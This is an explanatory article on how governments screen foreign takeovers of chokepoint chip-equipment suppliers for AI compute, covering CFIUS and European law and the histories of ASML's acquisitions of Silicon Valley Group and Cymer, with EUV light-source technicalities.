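# Foreign ownership review of chokepoint suppliers in the AI compute supply chain

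## How governments review foreign takeovers, and which chip suppliers AI depends on

Investment screening is government review of foreign purchases of companies, or of stakes in them, for risks to national security or public order. The government can approve a purchase, attach conditions, block it or, in many countries, reverse it after completion. Most reviews end in approval. A few concern chokepoint suppliers, which are companies that make products needed for advanced chipmaking and have few or no substitutes. The processors that train and run large AI models depend on several such companies, and a change of owner at one of them can move technology, factories or legal authority from one country to another.

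Screening therefore matters to compute governance, the attempt to influence AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. A better-known tool is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods or technology may go to a given country or user. Export controls apply to each shipment while the rule is in force, whereas a screening decision is usually made once, when the company is sold, and determines who will run it afterwards. Governments have made such decisions about chip companies since the 1980s, though for most of that time they did not have AI in mind.

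### From the AI chip back to its suppliers

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI processor, and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan builds its circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern or deposit material along it. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Advanced lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres in the best DUV machines, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres.

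ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine in the world and holds about 83% of the overall lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Nikon and Canon of Japan account for most of the rest. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. A standard EUV machine costs roughly $180 million and the newest type about $380 million. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's revenue at $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the $136.2 billion chip-equipment market. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan complete the top five.

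Even on a chip of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, DUV prints most of the layers, and EUV prints only a handful of the most demanding ones. DUV can also substitute for EUV, at a higher cost, if the manufacturer exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7-nanometre chip made this way takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, used this method to make a 7-nanometre processor for the phone and equipment company Huawei. Whether a supplier has "few or no substitutes" therefore depends partly on cost and yield, and a company that supplies only DUV parts can still be a chokepoint supplier.

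ASML in turn depends on suppliers for parts of its machines. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML has owned since 2013, makes the light sources that generate the DUV or EUV light. Trumpf, a German company, builds the powerful laser that drives the EUV source. Because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and installs its own sources in them, Cymer's share of EUV light sources is effectively 100%. In DUV, Cymer has one serious rival, Gigaphoton of Japan.

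The optics in ASML's EUV machines come from Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of the German optics company Zeiss. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, including glass, so the machines have to steer it with mirrors, and only Zeiss makes mirrors that are good enough. Zeiss has already begun preliminary designs for machines that ASML is still studying for the 2030s, so a rival would have to match today's mirrors while Zeiss and ASML work on the next ones.

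After a wafer is finished, an AI processor still has to be packaged with very fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of chips made by SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The stacks also need advanced lithography, and Counterpoint Research's *ASML 2025 Revenue Up 16% YoY* cites them as one reason to expect strong sales to memory makers in 2026. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory so densely that they work as one device. TSMC does most of this work for AI processors, and some is done by contract packagers, which package and test chips made by others. The largest contract packagers are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. Besi, a Dutch company, leads in machines for hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly, copper to copper, without solder. Packaging has more suppliers than lithography at almost every stage,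 so control over any one packager gives a government less leverage.

No single government can review a change of owner at all of these companies, because they are based in different countries. ASML and Besi are Dutch, Zeiss and Trumpf are German, TSMC is Taiwanese, and Cymer is American with a Dutch parent.

### How the American power grew

The US government gained the power to block foreign takeovers because of a proposed sale of a chip company. President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, by executive order in 1975, but for its first thirteen years the committee could do little more than study foreign investment. In 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy about 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the founding companies of Silicon Valley. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu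 withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil-services group, but US officials were worried about growing dependence on Japanese chipmakers. Unless the government declared a national emergency, they had no legal means to stop the sale and could only apply pressure.

In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, named after Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio. It lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover after finding both that credible evidence suggests the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security and that other laws do not give adequate protection. The amendment became section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which remains the legal basis for CFIUS's work. In 2007, after a dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations, Congress wrote the committee itself into statute.

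Until 2018, the United States could review only purchases that gave a foreign buyer control. An investor who took 15% of a start-up, with a board seat and access to its laboratory notebooks, could escape review. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended review to non-controlling stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. It also made some filings mandatory for the first time. The full regulations took effect in February 2020.

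### How a CFIUS case runs

CFIUS can now review any deal that gives a foreign person control of a US business, the non-controlling stakes just described, and some purchases of land near military sites. The US business can have a foreign parent. If a Chinese company buys a German company that has a subsidiary in California, CFIUS can review the acquisition of that subsidiary.

Filing is voluntary for most deals, but mandatory for certain investments in companies that make or develop critical technologies and for some deals in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the buyer. Buyers file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not reopen the deal unless, for instance, the parties misled it or broke a condition. If nobody notifies CFIUS of a purchase, it can still use its call-in power to review the deal, even after completion.

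The parties choose between a short declaration and a full notice. CFIUS sets out the stages and their time limits in its annual report for 2025:

| Stage | Time limit | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, no conclusion, or a review that CFIUS opens itself |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
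| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, often with conditions; withdrawal; referral to the president |
| President's decision | 15 days | No action, suspension, or prohibition, including forced sale |

The formal limit for reviewing a full notice is 120 days, but the process can take longer. Parties who run out of time withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and have frozen deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

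The Treasury chairs the committee and assesses the risk during those weeks with the departments of Defense, Commerce, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. They ask whether the buyer has the intent or ability to do harm, what weakness the target would expose, and how bad the result would be. Several of the considerations CFIUS lists apply closely to chokepoint suppliers, including whether the field has "few alternative suppliers", whether a buyer could exploit the target's position in a supply chain, and whether the target makes semiconductor manufacturing equipment. CFIUS also considers whether technology might pass through the buyer to someone else, which can happen even with a friendly buyer.

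If the committee finds a risk, it first looks for mitigation, meaning conditions that the buyer accepts so that the purchase can go ahead. In 2025 these included limits on transferring intellectual property, requirements to keep certain facilities in the United States, government-approved directors, guarantees of supply to the US government, and the sale of part of the business. At the end of the year CFIUS was monitoring 234 such agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits to check on them. That is few visits for conditions that may have to hold for decades, though outside auditors and resident security officers do part of the monitoring.

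If CFIUS decides that no conditions would be enough, it tells the parties, and most abandon the deal. The public may never learn why, because the law keeps filings confidential. Only a case that reaches the president ends in a public order, and even that order may not be final. CFIUS reports that it re-reviewed one deal that a presidential order had prohibited in 2025 and then adopted a mitigation agreement for it. This matches Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which President Biden blocked in January 2025 and President Trump allowed, with conditions, that June.

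### What CFIUS did in 2025

Parties made 347 filings with CFIUS in 2025, 140 of them declarations and 207 full notices. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's reading of the figures, notes that this was the first rise since 2022 and that it came entirely from declarations. CFIUS cleared 67% of cases within the first 30 or 45 days, excluding the time that some cases were frozen. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices and cleared 15 with mitigation agreements. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. They abandoned ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS saw no workable conditions or the parties refused the ones it proposed. The president decided two cases, bringing the total to nine in ten years, during which parties filed 2,263 notices.

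The presidential orders therefore understate the committee's influence. For every deal a president stopped in 2025, three or four were quietly abandoned, and an unknown number of buyers never made an offer because their lawyers advised against it.

Deals for chokepoint suppliers are a small part of these totals. Makers of chips and other electronic components were the target in 17 notices in 2025, up from four the year before. Industrial machinery, the category that includes chipmaking equipment, accounted for three. Because there are so few cases, an annual clearance rate is little help in predicting how CFIUS would treat the next bid for a company like Cymer.

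CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of candidates, examined 90 closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

### Screening in Europe

Europe has no equivalent of CFIUS. Each government screens purchases in its own territory under its own law, and the laws of the four countries with the most relevant cases differ in whom they cover:

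| Country | Main law | Buyers covered | When a chip company's buyer must file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Act and its ordinance, which has named chips and chipmaking tools since 2021 | Non-EU buyers, and any foreign buyer of an arms maker | From 20% of votes |
| Netherlands | Investment screening act known as Vifo, in force since June 2023 | Any buyer, Dutch ones included | From 10% of votes in the most sensitive technologies, semiconductors among them |
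| Italy | "Golden power" decree of 2012, widened several times | Non-EU buyers, and EU or Italian buyers in some sectors | From 10% for non-EU buyers |
| United Kingdom | National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022 | Any buyer, British ones included | Above 25% of shares or votes |

The Dutch act reaches back only to purchases made since September 2020, and the British act only to those made since November 2020, so neither covers most of the sales of the previous decade. Chinese buyers acquired a string of European semiconductor companies from 2015 to 2018 with little resistance, according to *Europe's door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar* (Green and Tordoir, 2026). People commonly assumed that ownership hardly mattered as long as plants stayed open and jobs stayed where they were.

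Governments have since become much more willing to intervene. Green and Tordoir, writing for the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, list interventions against Chinese purchases by Italy in 2021 (LPE), Germany in 2022 (Elmos, ERS and Siltronic), Britain in 2022 (Newport Wafer Fab) and the Netherlands in 2025 (Nexperia). Two entries need correction. The bidder for Siltronic, a silicon wafer maker, was GlobalWafers of Taiwan, and the deal lapsed because the German government had not finished its review by the deadline. At Nexperia, the Dutch government used an old law on the supply of essential goods rather than its screening act. Informal approval gives buyers little protection. Newport's buyer had spoken to the British government and received positive signals, according to Clifford Chance's *Trade tensions and supply chain resilience are reshaping FDI screening* (2026), but later had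 to undo the purchase. The British system also covers a very wide range of deals. It received 1,142 notifications in the last financial year, more than three times the CFIUS total, though many concerned routine reorganisations within a single company group.

In 2019, the European Union adopted a regulation that let governments warn each other about foreign purchases and let the European Commission give opinions on them, but it did not require any country to screen them. When the regulation entered into force, 14 member states had no screening mechanism, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The regulation covered only purchases made directly from outside the Union, so a foreign investor could avoid review by buying through a subsidiary in a member state such as Luxembourg, unless national law covered such purchases.

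In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), EU lawmakers acknowledge that some investors had used countries without screening "as a gateway into the internal market". The regulation requires every member state to screen foreign investments, including purchases through EU subsidiaries that a foreign investor controls. It also sets a minimum list of sectors in which a buyer must obtain approval before completing a purchase. The semiconductor entry covers lithography and advanced packaging tools, packaging itself, and the "core components or software" of chipmaking equipment, which includes the chokepoint suppliers ASML, Zeiss SMT and Besi. Every buyer from outside the EU must file, whether American or Chinese, because the rules may not discriminate between non-EU countries.

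Every country must also have a call-in power. For deals that need no prior approval, the power must last between 15 months and five years after completion. For deals that the buyer should have filed but did not, it must last at least two years.

Under the regulation, the country that hosts the target still makes the decision. It must give "due consideration" to what other governments and the Commission tell it, and explain any disagreement afterwards. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* stresses that the Commission gains no veto. Green and Tordoir consider the duty to explain a formality that will put little pressure on a reluctant government, and they want the power to decide to move to Brussels in the long run. They also warn that Chinese money can still enter through countries with weaker screening. This matters less for the companies discussed here,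 because nearly all of them are in the Netherlands and Germany, which both already screen. But a Dutch minister who rules on the sale of ASML or Besi answers to Dutch voters, even though the decision also affects chipmakers in many other countries.

The minimum rules do not cover some transactions. Purely passive shareholdings do not count, and new plants built by a foreign company need no prior approval, although a member state may choose to screen them. Green and Tordoir's central concern is Chinese-built factories in Europe, which they consider a harder problem than takeovers now that governments block those. The rules also do not cover purchases by European-owned buyers. If ASML bought another European supplier, only national laws such as the Dutch one could apply.

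The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. Deals already complete or under review on that date stay under the old rules, so national law governs every European case so far.

### Four questions for judging a case

A Dutch purchase of an American lithography company in 2001 and an American approach to a Dutch equipment maker in 2025 took place under different laws and in different political climates, but the same four questions apply to both.

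Whether any authority could review a sale depends on where the target operated, what the law covered on that date, who the buyer was and how large a stake it was buying. If no official had the power to stop a sale, we can't infer the government's judgement from the fact that it went through unopposed.

A government reviewing a foreign takeover may fear that technology will leak to a rival's military, that the foreign owner will cut off supply, or that the industry will leave the country. Each risk calls for a different remedy. Because reviews are confidential, the conditions a government places on a deal are often the best evidence of which risk it acted on. If it insists on the sale of one small unit, for example, it was probably worried about that unit.

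A supplier's technology, production and legal jurisdiction can end up in different countries after a foreign takeover. A buyer can own a factory abroad, leave its engineers where they are, and remain subject to the export controls of the seller's country. Cymer, for example, has a Dutch parent but operates in San Diego under American law.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a review had ended differently, so estimates rest on indirect evidence such as rival bids, the target's finances, and what the disappointed buyer did next. The target might have gone bankrupt, found a domestic buyer, or licensed the same technology to the same customer. A blocked buyer might have built its own version within a few years.

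## ASML buys Silicon Valley Group, 2001: lithography and military optics

In May 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group (SVG), the last large American maker of lithography machines, after CFIUS had investigated the purchase for national security risks. Most of the investigation concerned Tinsley Laboratories, a small SVG subsidiary that polished mirrors and lenses for spy satellites. A foreign company had also been interested in buying SVG's lithography business in 1989, when the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer still owned it.

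### Nikon and Perkin-Elmer, 1989 to 1990

Perkin-Elmer, a Connecticut company, put its chip-equipment business up for sale in April 1989. The business brought in about $200 million of the company's $1.2 billion in annual revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Capital Takes U.S. Out of Competition* (1989). Perkin-Elmer had just spent $100 million on a new lithography machine called Micrascan, and the company's president expected to "break even at best" on that money. American companies had dominated chip equipment ten years earlier, but Japanese companies had since overtaken them. Jerry Hutcheson, an industry analyst, thought the Japanese "would love to buy" the unit and that such a sale would be disastrous for American industry.

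By late November no American buyer had come forward, and Nikon was the leading bidder, according to a New York Times story summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Perkin-Elmer May Be Sold to Japanese Firm* (1989). IBM was Perkin-Elmer's biggest customer and was funding the development of its next machines, but it did not want to own a toolmaker. The trade publication Tech Monitor expected the US government to allow a Japanese purchase if the alternative was closure. Three days after the New York Times story, Nikon said it was not in talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nikon Not In Perkin-Elmer Talks* (1989) reported that Nikon had held talks earlier in the year and had broken them off partly because it worried how Americans would react to another Japanese purchase of an important technology company.

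Those worries were justified, as members of Congress and industry executives objected to a Japanese buyer. Robert Noyce, who had co-founded Intel, told a Senate subcommittee that Nikon had a history of delaying the arrival of new machines in the United States. Noyce chaired Sematech, a consortium that the government and chip companies funded to improve American chipmaking. In its survey, Sematech accused Nikon of supplying one generation of machine mainly to Japanese chipmakers for two years. Nikon denied this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Charges Resurface That Nikon Favors Japanese*, saying it had shipped six prototypes to American companies about eight months before commercial deliveries began. A Nikon executive added that Noyce was appealing to Congress because the Bush administration planned to cut Sematech's budget. American chipmakers feared that a Japanese owner would serve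 their Japanese competitors first.

Perkin-Elmer sold its lithography business to Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a Californian maker of other chip equipment. IBM and SVG's *Stockholders Agreement* (1997) dates the transfer agreement to 15 May 1990 and records that IBM bought 600,000 shares as part of it. Tech Monitor reported when the sale closed that IBM had also promised substantial orders and research money, and that Sematech had begun a joint development programme with SVG. The factory stayed in Wilton, Connecticut. Perkin-Elmer had already sold its separate electron-beam unit to ETEC, a new company with money from IBM, DuPont, Micron and others. The market researcher Dataquest, in *Perkin-Elmer Electron Beam Unit Sold to ETEC* (1990), thought the investors had mainly business motives, although the deal looked like another rescue by American industry.

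The president had been able to block foreign takeovers since 1988, but Nikon never signed a deal for him to block. Political hostility drove Nikon off, and IBM's orders and money made an American buyer possible. Something similar seems to have happened in 1996. Tonelson (2001), in *What We Fail to Grasp*, a newspaper article opposing the sale to ASML, wrote that the Clinton administration had helped SVG avoid a takeover by Canon.

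### The EUV research consortium and its foreign members

In the mid-1990s, three Department of Energy national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, did most American research on EUV lithography. When the department stopped funding it, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million over three years, the full cost of the work. Other US companies could join for at least $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The consortium was willing to let any company make the machines if it built them in the United States and delivered them to members first.

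The Commerce Department described the next generation of lithography as an opportunity for the United States "to regain leadership in international markets". The agreement with the laboratories therefore contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which essentially required participants to use intellectual property from the project to support American manufacturing, as VerWey (2024) explains in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The Department of Energy kept the right to use the inventions for defence without paying royalties.

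The consortium still needed a toolmaker that could turn a laboratory system into a production machine. The most likely American candidates were SVG and a smaller company, Ultratech Stepper. Neither sent anyone to the launch, but SVG joined later. Nikon and Canon led the world market, but the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to them. Intel pushed for ASML instead. Some officials objected that a foreign company would end up with research that American taxpayers had funded.

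ASML signed a contract with the consortium in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). According to VerWey, it promised to build an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the components of its future EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what it learned from a parallel European research programme. Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, said the factory would supply all of ASML's US sales if EUV proved viable, according to an EE Times report quoted in an online discussion, *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025). Soon afterwards, the German chipmaker Infineon offered $10 million and negotiated its own entry over the Commerce Department's objections.

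The factory never took the form that Moniz described. ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven in the Netherlands and ships them to American customers. The promise was tied to EUV, which took another twenty years to reach mass production, and the consortium had dissolved long before then.

ASML joined the consortium, with the government's consent, almost two years before its purchase of SVG closed, so a veto in 2001 would not have kept it out of EUV. This timing contradicts a common account, repeated in the same online discussion, that ASML obtained its rights to American EUV research by buying SVG.

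### The review of the SVG purchase

SVG had been looking for a partner since early 1999. ASML held talks with it that autumn but withdrew to concentrate on raising production, because chip companies were ordering machines faster than ASML could build them. It resumed talks in July 2000. The deal, announced on 2 October, valued SVG at $1.6 billion in ASML shares, a premium of 58% over its market price. ASML's *ASM Lithography Holding NV to acquire Silicon Valley Group Inc* (2000) gave the reasons: SVG was quick to bring out new technology, ASML was good at producing machines in volume, and SVG's optical skills would complement those of Zeiss. The deal combined the world's second and fourth largest lithography companies, but the Justice Department raised no competition objection and ended its waiting period early, on 3 November.

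The companies notified CFIUS on 13 December 2000, according to the *Schedule 14A* that Silicon Valley Group sent to stockholders before their vote. The committee had 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation, a period that would have ended on 12 January, eight days before President Clinton left office. Tonelson complained that Clinton's senior advisers had shown little interest in the case. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah asked the Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, to order a full investigation, which would have left the decision to the incoming Bush administration.

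On 5 January the companies withdrew their filing. ASML's *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group announce intent to withdraw* (2001) presented this as a way to give officials more time, and the withdrawal had the effect Bennett wanted. The companies filed again on 5 February, and ASML (2001) now disclosed that the government's questions centred on Tinsley. Two days later SVG's stockholders approved the merger with about 99.4% of the votes cast (Silicon Valley Group, 2001).

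The second 30-day period also ended without clearance. On 7 March the companies confirmed that CFIUS would investigate for another 45 days, which ASML's *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group confirm CFIUS to conduct 45-day review* (2001) called a disappointing but brief delay. Full investigations were rare. CFIUS had reviewed some 1,400 deals since 1988, but Tonelson counted only about a dozen full investigations during the Clinton years. The investigation also ended without clearance, and on 24 April the companies said that CFIUS would have to send its recommendation to the president, according to ASML's *Presidential review required for approval of the merger* (2001). The companies reached an agreement with the committee on 3 May, and President Bush issued no order against the purchase.

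The takeover closed later that month. SVG's stockholders received a fixed number of ASML shares, so the deal was worth less after ASML's share price fell following the announcement. Bruns (2001), in *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics*, values the deal at $1.2 billion. She also writes that it spent seven months in the CFIUS process, but that is the time from the announcement to the agreement. CFIUS had an active filing for about 110 days, in two periods separated by a month in which the companies talked to officials without a deadline.

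### Tinsley's mirrors and the Pentagon's objection

Tinsley, which SVG had owned since 1997, employed about 120 people in Richmond, California, and shaped and polished lenses and mirrors to very high accuracy. Tonelson wrote that it was the only maker of many of the mirrors and lenses in American spy-satellite cameras, and that much of the intelligence US commanders used in the 1991 Gulf War came from its technology. Tinsley also made the optics that corrected the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred vision, and its products were used in lasers that the national laboratories were developing for missile defence.

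The same skill was useful for making mirrors for EUV machines, and in 1997 the American consortium had chosen Tinsley to make the optical surfaces for its prototype. Tinsley had also worked with Japanese researchers in the early 1990s on one of the first two-mirror EUV imaging systems.

How much military work Tinsley still did by 2001 is uncertain. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported in January that the company had carried out no US government orders for some time. A month later ASML said that Tinsley did "a limited amount" of defence-related work. Tonelson made the strongest claims, but he was arguing against the sale and worked for a research group with ties to American business. Military work cannot have brought in much money, since Tinsley's total revenue in fiscal 2000 was about $17 million. But Tinsley's skill probably mattered more to the Pentagon than its current orders,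 because a government that needs a new satellite mirror every few years needs someone who still knows how to polish it.

The Pentagon feared that Tinsley's technology "could fall into the wrong hands", according to the trade report *ASM Litho Closes Silicon Valley Group Deal* (2001). Officials did not suspect the Dutch government, but Tonelson described a less direct route through ASML's business partners. ASML worked closely with Taiwanese chipmakers that were sending more and more advanced production to China, and it bought its lenses from Zeiss, which had offices in Libya, Syria, China and India. He argued that US export controls would become practically irrelevant if ASML moved Tinsley's work abroad.

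This last point was too strong. Sending controlled technical data out of the United States requires a licence no matter who owns the company, so the move would have needed American permission. But Tonelson was right that export law is weaker against new work done elsewhere. A foreign parent could have claimed that a European laboratory invented an improved mirror, and American officials would have struggled to prove that the knowledge came from California.

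### The agreement with CFIUS

Under the agreement, ASML had six months to consider what to do with Tinsley, including a "good-faith effort" to sell it. If it did not sell, it could keep the company under restrictions set by CFIUS, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001). *ASM Gets OK on Silicon Valley Buy* (2001) reported that Doug Dunn, ASML's chief executive, told journalists he would look for an American buyer and that the restrictions would otherwise be "strict". ASML did not have to sell Tinsley, but it had a strong reason to, because a polishing company it could not freely manage was of little use to it.

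ASML also accepted other obligations, which were meant to protect lens technology and maintain operations in the United States, according to a May 2001 EE Times report quoted in *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*. Dunn said many of them matched what ASML had already planned. If he was right, those conditions had little effect on the company.

On 18 December 2001, almost seven months after the takeover closed, Tinsley's Dutch parent, ASML, sold it to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts company with about 200 employees that made space and military optics. Neither side disclosed the price. The sale included Tinsley's satellite optics but not its lithography work, which ASML (2001) announced would transfer to ASML.

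ASML estimated Tinsley's 2001 sales at $12 million. SVG had sold $842 million of equipment in fiscal 2000, so the sale of Tinsley removed 1% to 2% of the business ASML had bought. At the original offer's ratio of price to sales, Tinsley would have accounted for about $23 million of the $1.6 billion offer.

This small sale is good evidence that CFIUS was trying to prevent the leakage of military optics. Selling a polishing company would not have helped keep lithography under American ownership, and a committee with that aim would probably not have let ASML retain the part of Tinsley's work that served chipmaking. The promises about American operations suggest that CFIUS also gave some thought to the industry's future, but they covered only where the work was done, not who owned the business.

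### Did the United States give away its lithography industry?

After the takeover, no American company could compete to supply the most advanced lithography machines. VerWey goes slightly too far in writing that the last American supplier of lithography tools had ceased to exist, since Ultratech remained in a niche. Tonelson had warned about losing this capacity before the takeover. He wrote that Washington had spent more than $1 billion since 1987 to keep a world-class lithography industry in American hands, and he questioned whether a company that had benefited from public money should be sold abroad for private gain.

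SVG was a weak basis for such an industry. In 1999 it sold 50 lithography machines, compared with 270 for Nikon and 195 for ASML, according to *The lithography equipment marketplace* (Castellano, 2001). Its lithography revenue was $236 million, while Nikon's and ASML's were each well over $1 billion. Intel accounted for about 56% of SVG's total sales that fiscal year. SVG believed its lithography business had to sell worldwide to succeed in the long term, but according to its *Form 10-K* (Silicon Valley Group, 1999), it had not broken into the Japanese and Pacific Rim markets, where much of the demand was.

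Silicon Valley Group returned to profit in fiscal 2000, earning $46.8 million after a $25 million loss the year before, and its sales rose by 78%. It reported orders for 106 Micrascan machines at the end of that year. But the whole industry was booming then, and world chip sales fell by 32% in 2001.

SVG also had optics that ASML wanted. Its machines combined mirrors with lenses, while its competitors used only lenses. By SVG's figures, its newest 193-nanometre machine needed 2 kilograms of calcium fluoride, a lens material, compared with 50 for an all-lens design, which cut the material cost from $500,000 to $20,000. Castellano thought SVG's patents could become an advantage at 157 nanometres, the wavelength chipmakers expected to use next. Intel had put $15 million into SVG's 157-nanometre work, according to Computable. The industry later abandoned that wavelength and improved its 193-nanometre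 machines with immersion instead, so the advantage was smaller than it had seemed in 2001.

SVG's board told stockholders that it had considered staying independent but preferred the merger because SVG had strong competitors, few customers and high research costs. Its bankers had approached other companies and found little interest. The board's account is not neutral, because it was trying to win a vote and some executives stood to receive payments and consulting contracts, but it fits the earlier history. Perkin-Elmer had struggled to find an American buyer for the same business in 1989, and political opposition had kept out Nikon and Canon, the two other large lithography companies. That left SVG to choose between selling to ASML and staying independent with Intel as its main customer.

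American chipmakers had opposed Nikon but supported ASML. Dunn thanked both companies' customers and the US Semiconductor Industry Association for their backing during the review. The US alliance with the Netherlands helped, and even Tonelson conceded that sounding the alarm about Dutch buyers "seems almost comical". Japan was an American ally too, so the alliance doesn't fully explain the different response. The difference was commercial rivalry. Japan had large chipmakers that competed with American ones and might get the best machines first. The Netherlands had no chip industry of that size, and according to VerWey both the American and the Japanese chip industries saw it as neutral ground.

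SVG's product lines mostly disappeared. ASML had said it would keep the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and the furnaces that deposit thin films, although SVG had only about 3% of the market for coating machines. At the end of 2002, ASML announced that it would close the coating business and sell the furnace business. It no longer sells Micrascan machines either. The factory in Wilton, Connecticut, survived and grew. It is ASML's largest research and manufacturing site in the United States and had more than 2,000 employees when the Commerce Department welcomed an expansion there in 2022. The plant and its engineers are still subject to American law, but ASML decides in Veldhoven what they build.

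Judging by its larger competitors, an independent SVG probably would not have become an American supplier of EUV machines. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon did so in 2011, after the cost of development had risen far beyond early estimates. ASML needed money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC in 2012 to finish developing EUV. Intel provided about $4 billion of it, and in principle could have spent that on SVG instead. But Intel wanted a working machine and had been willing since 1999 to get it from a Dutch company. Buying SVG then brought ASML closer to Intel, which had long relied on SVG for its lithography tools. VerWey considers this an important gain from the deal.

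American ownership would not have guaranteed continued investment either. TRW, an American defence company, was developing EUV light sources for the consortium when Northrop Grumman, also American, bought it. Northrop then left the field and in 2004 donated the EUV patents and know-how to the University of Central Florida. CFIUS had no power to review Northrop's purchase of TRW because the buyer was American.

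## ASML buys Cymer, 2013: the light source

After Northrop Grumman gave up on EUV light sources, Cymer of San Diego was the main American company still developing one. In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy it. Weak light sources were the main obstacle to using EUV machines in production, and ASML wanted direct control over fixing the problem. CFIUS approved the purchase in less than three months.

### How an EUV source works

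An EUV source makes its light from hot tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator inside a vacuum chamber shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 25 micrometres wide and travelling at 70 metres per second. The laser beam that heats each droplet is much wider than the droplet, so a weak pre-pulse first flattens the droplet into a pancake about as wide as the beam. Otherwise, most of the beam's energy would miss. A far stronger main pulse then turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. A tin atom loses up to 13, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the plasma gives off light of many wavelengths, including the 13.5 nanometres the machine needs.

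The plasma shines in every direction. A curved collector mirror catches a little under half of the light and focuses it through a small opening into the lithography machine. The laser beam comes in through a hole in the middle of this mirror.

The collector mirror is hard to keep clean because it faces a stream of tin debris and fast ions. Engineers fill the chamber with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the ions and reacts with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. Some of the stannane breaks up on the way out and leaves its tin behind. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (2017), by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, describes the collector as arguably the most critical part for the source's working life. Most of these researchers worked for ASML in San Diego, and several had come from Cymer.

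### Why source power limits wafers per hour

The light-sensitive coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of energy per square centimetre. The exposure time is that energy times the exposed area, divided by the power reaching the wafer, so doubling the power halves the time.

Very little of the source's power reaches the wafer, because each EUV mirror reflects less than 70% of the light. After ten reflections, about 2% remains, before other losses. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that a machine printing 100 wafers an hour needs more than 200 watts from its source to deliver about half a watt to the wafer. To produce those 200 watts, the laser has to supply more than 20 kilowatts. Only about 5% of the laser's energy becomes usable EUV light, and much of that light misses the collector or is absorbed by the hydrogen.

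In October 2012 Cymer's sources were running at no more than 11 watts in customers' plants, according to ASML (2012). A machine with such a source could print seven wafers an hour, enough for research but too slow for commercial production. The table compares that with later figures, the last two from a February 2026 Reuters report.

| Source | Power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At customers' plants, October 2012 | 11 W | 7 |
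| In the laboratory, October 2012 | 30 W | 18 (projected) |
| ASML's target for production in 2014 | 105 W | 69 |
| Current machines, February 2026 | 600 W | 220 |
| Planned for 2030 | 1,000 W | 330 |

The machines process about 0.6 wafers an hour per watt at the three lower powers, but less than 0.4 at 600 watts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different machines, but a decline is expected because a machine also spends time moving the wafer between exposures, and brighter light does not shorten that time.

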